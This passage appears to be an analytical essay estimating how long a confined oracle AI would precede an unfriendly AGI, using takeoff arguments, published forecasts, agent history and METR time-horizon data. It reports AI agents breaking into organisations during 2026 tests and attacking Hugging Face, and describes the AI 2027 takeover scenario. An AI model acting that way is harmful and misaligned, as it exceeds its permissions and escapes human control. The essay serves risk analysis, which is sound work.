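Another commenter asked where the world would have moved to, and how. This commenter wrote that a slow takeoff would give people more time, but they would still need a friendly AI, or some other protection, before somebody built an unfriendly one. As the one exception, the commenter suggested that if researchers learned to copy human brains into software fairly soon, the copied minds might arrive before AI became dangerous.

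Armstrong's remark was about how useful oracles would be, and they might not stay useful throughout a long window. Suppose, with invented dates, that an oracle reaches human level in 2034, companies replace most oracles with agents by 2038, and no AI could defeat humanity until 2046. The window lasts at least 12 years, but oracles are the leading kind of AI for only four of them, and researchers might learn little about the agents of 2046 from experiments done in those four years. The commenter was still right that the other eight years are worth having, because researchers could use them to experiment on the agents.

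In a note for the Oxford institute where Armstrong worked, Cotton-Barratt and Ord said they thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end well than a fast one. They defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts years or decades, and a fast one as one that lasts months, weeks or days. A slow takeoff would give safety researchers time to study something close to the dangerous system, which might make their work several times more valuable. It would also give concern time to spread through society, which might bring in hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before.

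Cotton-Barratt and Ord added that competitors would have time to catch up with the leader, so a fault in one AI would be less likely to decide the whole outcome. They didn't claim that having many competing AIs would be good overall. For an oracle, the advantage is doubtful because every extra owner shortens the expected window.

They concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff but aim today's safety research at a fast one. Researchers will do much less work overall if takeoff is fast, so each piece done beforehand matters more. The same reasoning supports preparing for a window of a few weeks, for example by building the isolated hardware and choosing the questions before any oracle exists. If the window lasts ten years, people will have time to improve on those preparations.

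An oracle could also slow down takeoff. If a person needs a week to implement each improvement it suggests, 50 improvements would take nearly a year, however quickly the oracle generates them. An impatient owner could remove this delay by converting the oracle into an agent.

### Published estimates

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the window, but several people have estimated similar intervals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote about how soon other groups would be able to destroy the world after the first group could. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett asked in 2020 how long a superintelligent oracle will take to follow a "weak" AGI, a milestone short of full generality (*After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*). In 2021, casens asked a similar question there about the first superintelligent AI (*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will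 it be*).

The AI Futures Project forecasts the time from an "automated coder" to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave his estimate on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work, measured by economic value, to AI that can do all of it.

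| Source | Interval | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | From the first group able to destroy the world to five others | 2 years |
| casens and Barnett's questions, late October 2025 | From weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle | Median 22.4 months; middle half of the forecast 5 months to 13 years |
| The same | From weak AGI to superintelligent AI | Median 32.6 months |
| AXRP (Lifland) | From automated coder to superintelligence | Median 2 years; 20% chance of more than 10 |
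| Open Philanthropy (Davidson) | From 20% to 100% of cognitive work | Median 3 years; 10% chance of less than 4 months, 10% of more than 20 years |
| Open Philanthropy (Davidson) | From AGI to superintelligence | Less than a year |

To get from any of these to the window, one has to adjust both ends. Let *L* be the length of the published interval. If the oracle arrives *x* years after the interval begins and unfriendly AGI arrives *y* years after it ends, then

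W = *L* − *x* + *y*

where *y* is negative if unfriendly AGI arrives before the interval ends. Take Lifland's median of two years, and suppose the oracle appears one year after the automated coder. If unfriendly AGI arrives six months before superintelligence, the window is half a year. If it arrives three years after superintelligence, the window is four years. The forecast contains neither *x* nor *y*, and they can easily matter more than *L*.

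Yudkowsky's two years is hardly a forecast. He gives no calculation for it, and elsewhere in the essay he imagines a rival destroying the world six months, one year or three years later. His point was that safety research has a deadline. The two years also cover only the time until five more groups are able to cause a disaster, so the window includes the further time until a disaster happens. If one group can cause a disaster during the first two years and six can after that, each with the 5% yearly risk from the earlier examples, the median wait is about four years. If the first oracle is too weak to destroy the world even after conversion, the window also includes the time AI takes to become strong enough.

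The correction for Barnett's question depends on what counts as the first oracle. If only a superintelligent oracle counts, the 22.4 months pass before the window opens, so the forecast has no bearing on the window's length. If a weak AGI that only answers questions counts, the window includes all 22.4 months, unless an unfriendly AGI arrives before they end.

Metaculus forecasters are very unsure how long the gap would last. In February 2025 they gave a 3.1% chance that it would be shorter than a day and a 14.6% chance that it would be longer than 30 years. The median forecast has moved little, from 19.7 months in late 2024 to 21.2 and then 22.4 months in autumn 2025. The upper quartile has moved more, from about ten years in late 2024 to eight in February 2025 and 13 that October.

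It is tempting to subtract one Metaculus median from the other. The result, 32.6 − 22.4 = 10.2 months, looks like the time between the first superintelligent oracle and a superintelligent AI that does more than answer questions. In late 2024 the same subtraction gave 42.2 − 19.7 = 22.5 months, using the figures shown with Barnett's question. But the difference between two medians can be very different from the median difference. Suppose these three histories are equally likely:

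| History | Oracle | Other superintelligent AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| B | 2034 | 2044 | 10 years |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2034 and 2041, seven years apart, but the median gap is one year. Similarly, Lifland's median dates for an automated coder and for an AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years.

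A superintelligent AI might also be friendly, and the oracle might not come first. In autumn 2024, forecasters answering Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* gave a 77% chance that the oracle would come first.

Lifland's two-year median has more reasoning behind it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the speed of takeoff depends largely on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take 2.8 years when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and 7.4 years when each takes 1.2 times as long.

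With Lifland's median assumptions, the ratio is about 1.2, though 38% of the model's simulations have a ratio below 1. These ratios leave out growth in computing power, which the full model includes and which speeds up takeoff. In December 2025, after adjusting for what the model omits, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

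Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how fast takeoff goes than on when it starts, and even the start date is uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, found in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing one assumption about how AI's abilities grow could move the date from 2028 to 2049. In a later update, the AI Futures Project allowed for the time needed to train each improved AI, which made its forecast takeoff somewhat slower. It also said that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments slowed AI down, the interval would be longer.

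In *AI 2027*, the project's best-known scenario, the length of the window depends heavily on the choice of endpoint. AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027, and in the worse of the two endings it kills nearly everyone in 2030. Lifland told AXRP that people had already lost by the end of 2027, so dating the end of the window by the killings would make it about two years too long. The AI delays the killings because it loses little by waiting and wants to be sure that its robots and factories can run without people. Lifland added that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

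Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do all cognitive work takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) as training one to do 20% of it. Without help from AI, he expected developers to add about half a factor of ten a year, so an increase of 10,000 times, or four factors of ten, would take eight years. In a fuller model, in which AI does a growing share of the research, it takes about five years. When he ran that model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years.

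Most of those three years would pass before the window opened, because the interval ends with AGI. Davidson thinks that by then AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. If he is right, unfriendly AGI would not require more capable AI, and the window would last only until somebody turned an oracle into an agent with bad goals. His model can't predict when that would happen, because it forecasts economic growth and the share of work that AI can do, but not whether an AI understands its own situation or is good at deceiving people.

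### From chatbots to agents

Language models have already gone from answering questions to acting, so they offer a partial test of how long the window might last. OpenAI published GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The agent programs of spring 2023 were too unreliable to be widely useful. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent, on 24 February 2025. Claude Code was arguably among the first agents that many people used for serious work.

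The first serious unauthorised actions came in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports break-ins during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. GPT-4's release in March 2023 is a third possible starting point.

| Event taken as the end | From GPT-3 | From ChatGPT | From GPT-4 |
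|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT, March 2023 | 2.8 years | 4 months | 16 days |
| Preview of Claude Code, February 2025 | 4.7 years | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models, from April 2026 | 5.9 years | 3.4 years | 3.1 years |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 6.1 years | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Unfriendly AGI | Over 6 years so far | Almost 4 years so far | Over 3 years so far |

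The gap ranges from 16 days to more than six years, depending on which dates are used, and by Dai's definition it hasn't ended.

The longer gaps probably overstate how much time people would have after a human-level oracle arrives, because developers spent much of those gaps making the underlying models more capable.

The count could instead start when models first matched professionals at answering hard questions, but by then people were already building agents from the same models. Anthropic released the preview of Claude Code on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran it, so the public never had the new model without the agent. If human-level AI arrives in the same way, there may never be a time when oracles exist without comparable agents. This resembles Armstrong's slow takeoff, in which the world moves beyond oracles before AI becomes dangerous. Dai's window could still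 open if the first human-level AI spent a while only answering questions, but many practised agents would already exist.

Other features of the record suggest a longer window. Even the latest dated event in the table comes before the end of the window that Dai had in mind. The companies also wanted to build agents and raced each other to sell them, whereas an owner who wanted to keep an oracle confined would presumably take longer to produce an agent, or never produce one.

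### How long agents can work alone

METR's "time horizon" roughly measures how competent the agents became. Testers first find out how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in programming. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. An AI with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
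|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The last value is only a lower limit, because METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

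These figures help explain the sequence of events. Auto-GPT ran on a model that could be trusted with only a few minutes' work, which probably explains why it got stuck in loops. When Claude Code appeared, its model could complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. By the time agents were breaking into companies, the best models could manage tasks that take a person a day or two. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

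An agent that took control from people would presumably have to carry out much longer plans. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019, while other readings from 2026 give about four months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, simple extrapolation gives these waiting times:

| Target horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
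|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 100 working years | 3.3 years | 4.5 years | 7.3 years |

Nobody knows which horizon matters, but if growth stays exponential, going from a month to a century takes only a few more years. Even for the narrower job of replacing a company's programmers, Kokotajlo wondered in the AI Futures Project's post whether a horizon of one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. He also thought the recent speed-up might fade, because companies had been rapidly increasing the practice they gave their models and couldn't keep up that pace. The AI Futures Project has since given more weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

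None of these waiting times is an estimate of the window. A time horizon measures whether an agent can finish a well-defined task, usually unopposed, not whether its goals are bad or whether people could stop it. It is a better clue to how quickly a converted oracle could act competently. If agents can already work alone for months when the first oracle arrives, its owner can use their training methods to give a converted oracle the practice it needs in less time.

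### Months, years or decades

Suppose all the owners of oracles together produce an unfriendly AGI at a constant yearly rate. A median window of a given length then requires the following risks:

| Median window | Yearly risk, all owners together | Yearly risk for each of ten equal owners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 13% |
| 5 years | 13% | 1.4% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 0.35% |

A window of only months would therefore require either one very reckless owner or several fairly reckless ones. A window this short is more likely if the builders make the oracle by restricting a trained agent, if rivals are only weeks behind, and if takeoff is fast enough for a small mistake to become irreversible. The best AI models of 2026 have already had extensive practice at acting, so an oracle made from one would meet the first condition. The nearest rivals may be close enough to meet the second. Takeoff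 speed is unknown, as is the chance that an oracle made from an agent would have dangerous goals. If that chance is small, the window could last for years.

The window could also last years if takeoff were slower, or if the oracle had never learned to act and needed long training to do so. Political restraint might extend the window less. While writing *AI 2027*, Lifland and his colleagues tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in a two- or three-month slowdown. He told AXRP that they had trouble finding a version that seemed realistic, because a longer slowdown required such unlikely politics. But a government that had seen a working oracle might behave differently from the ones they imagined.

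The window could last decades only if takeoff were very slow or a strict agreement held for that long. A slow takeoff is possible: Lifland gives a 20% chance that takeoff lasts more than ten years, and Davidson gives a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20, although the window could be shorter than the takeoff. An agreement would be needed for *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which relies on decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Even this plan would gain only one decade, since superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

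Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that restraint by every powerful group would only postpone the deadline, because better algorithms and more plentiful computers would let weaker and weaker groups build AGI. He thought only a complete halt to progress in hardware and software, everywhere on Earth, would remove the deadline. If the number of groups with an oracle doubled every two years, there would be about 1,000 times as many after 20 years. To keep the total risk at 3.4% a year, each group would then have to be about 1,000 times safer than the first one was at the start. An agreement meant to last for decades would therefore have to limit how many groups have oracles, as well as what they do with them.
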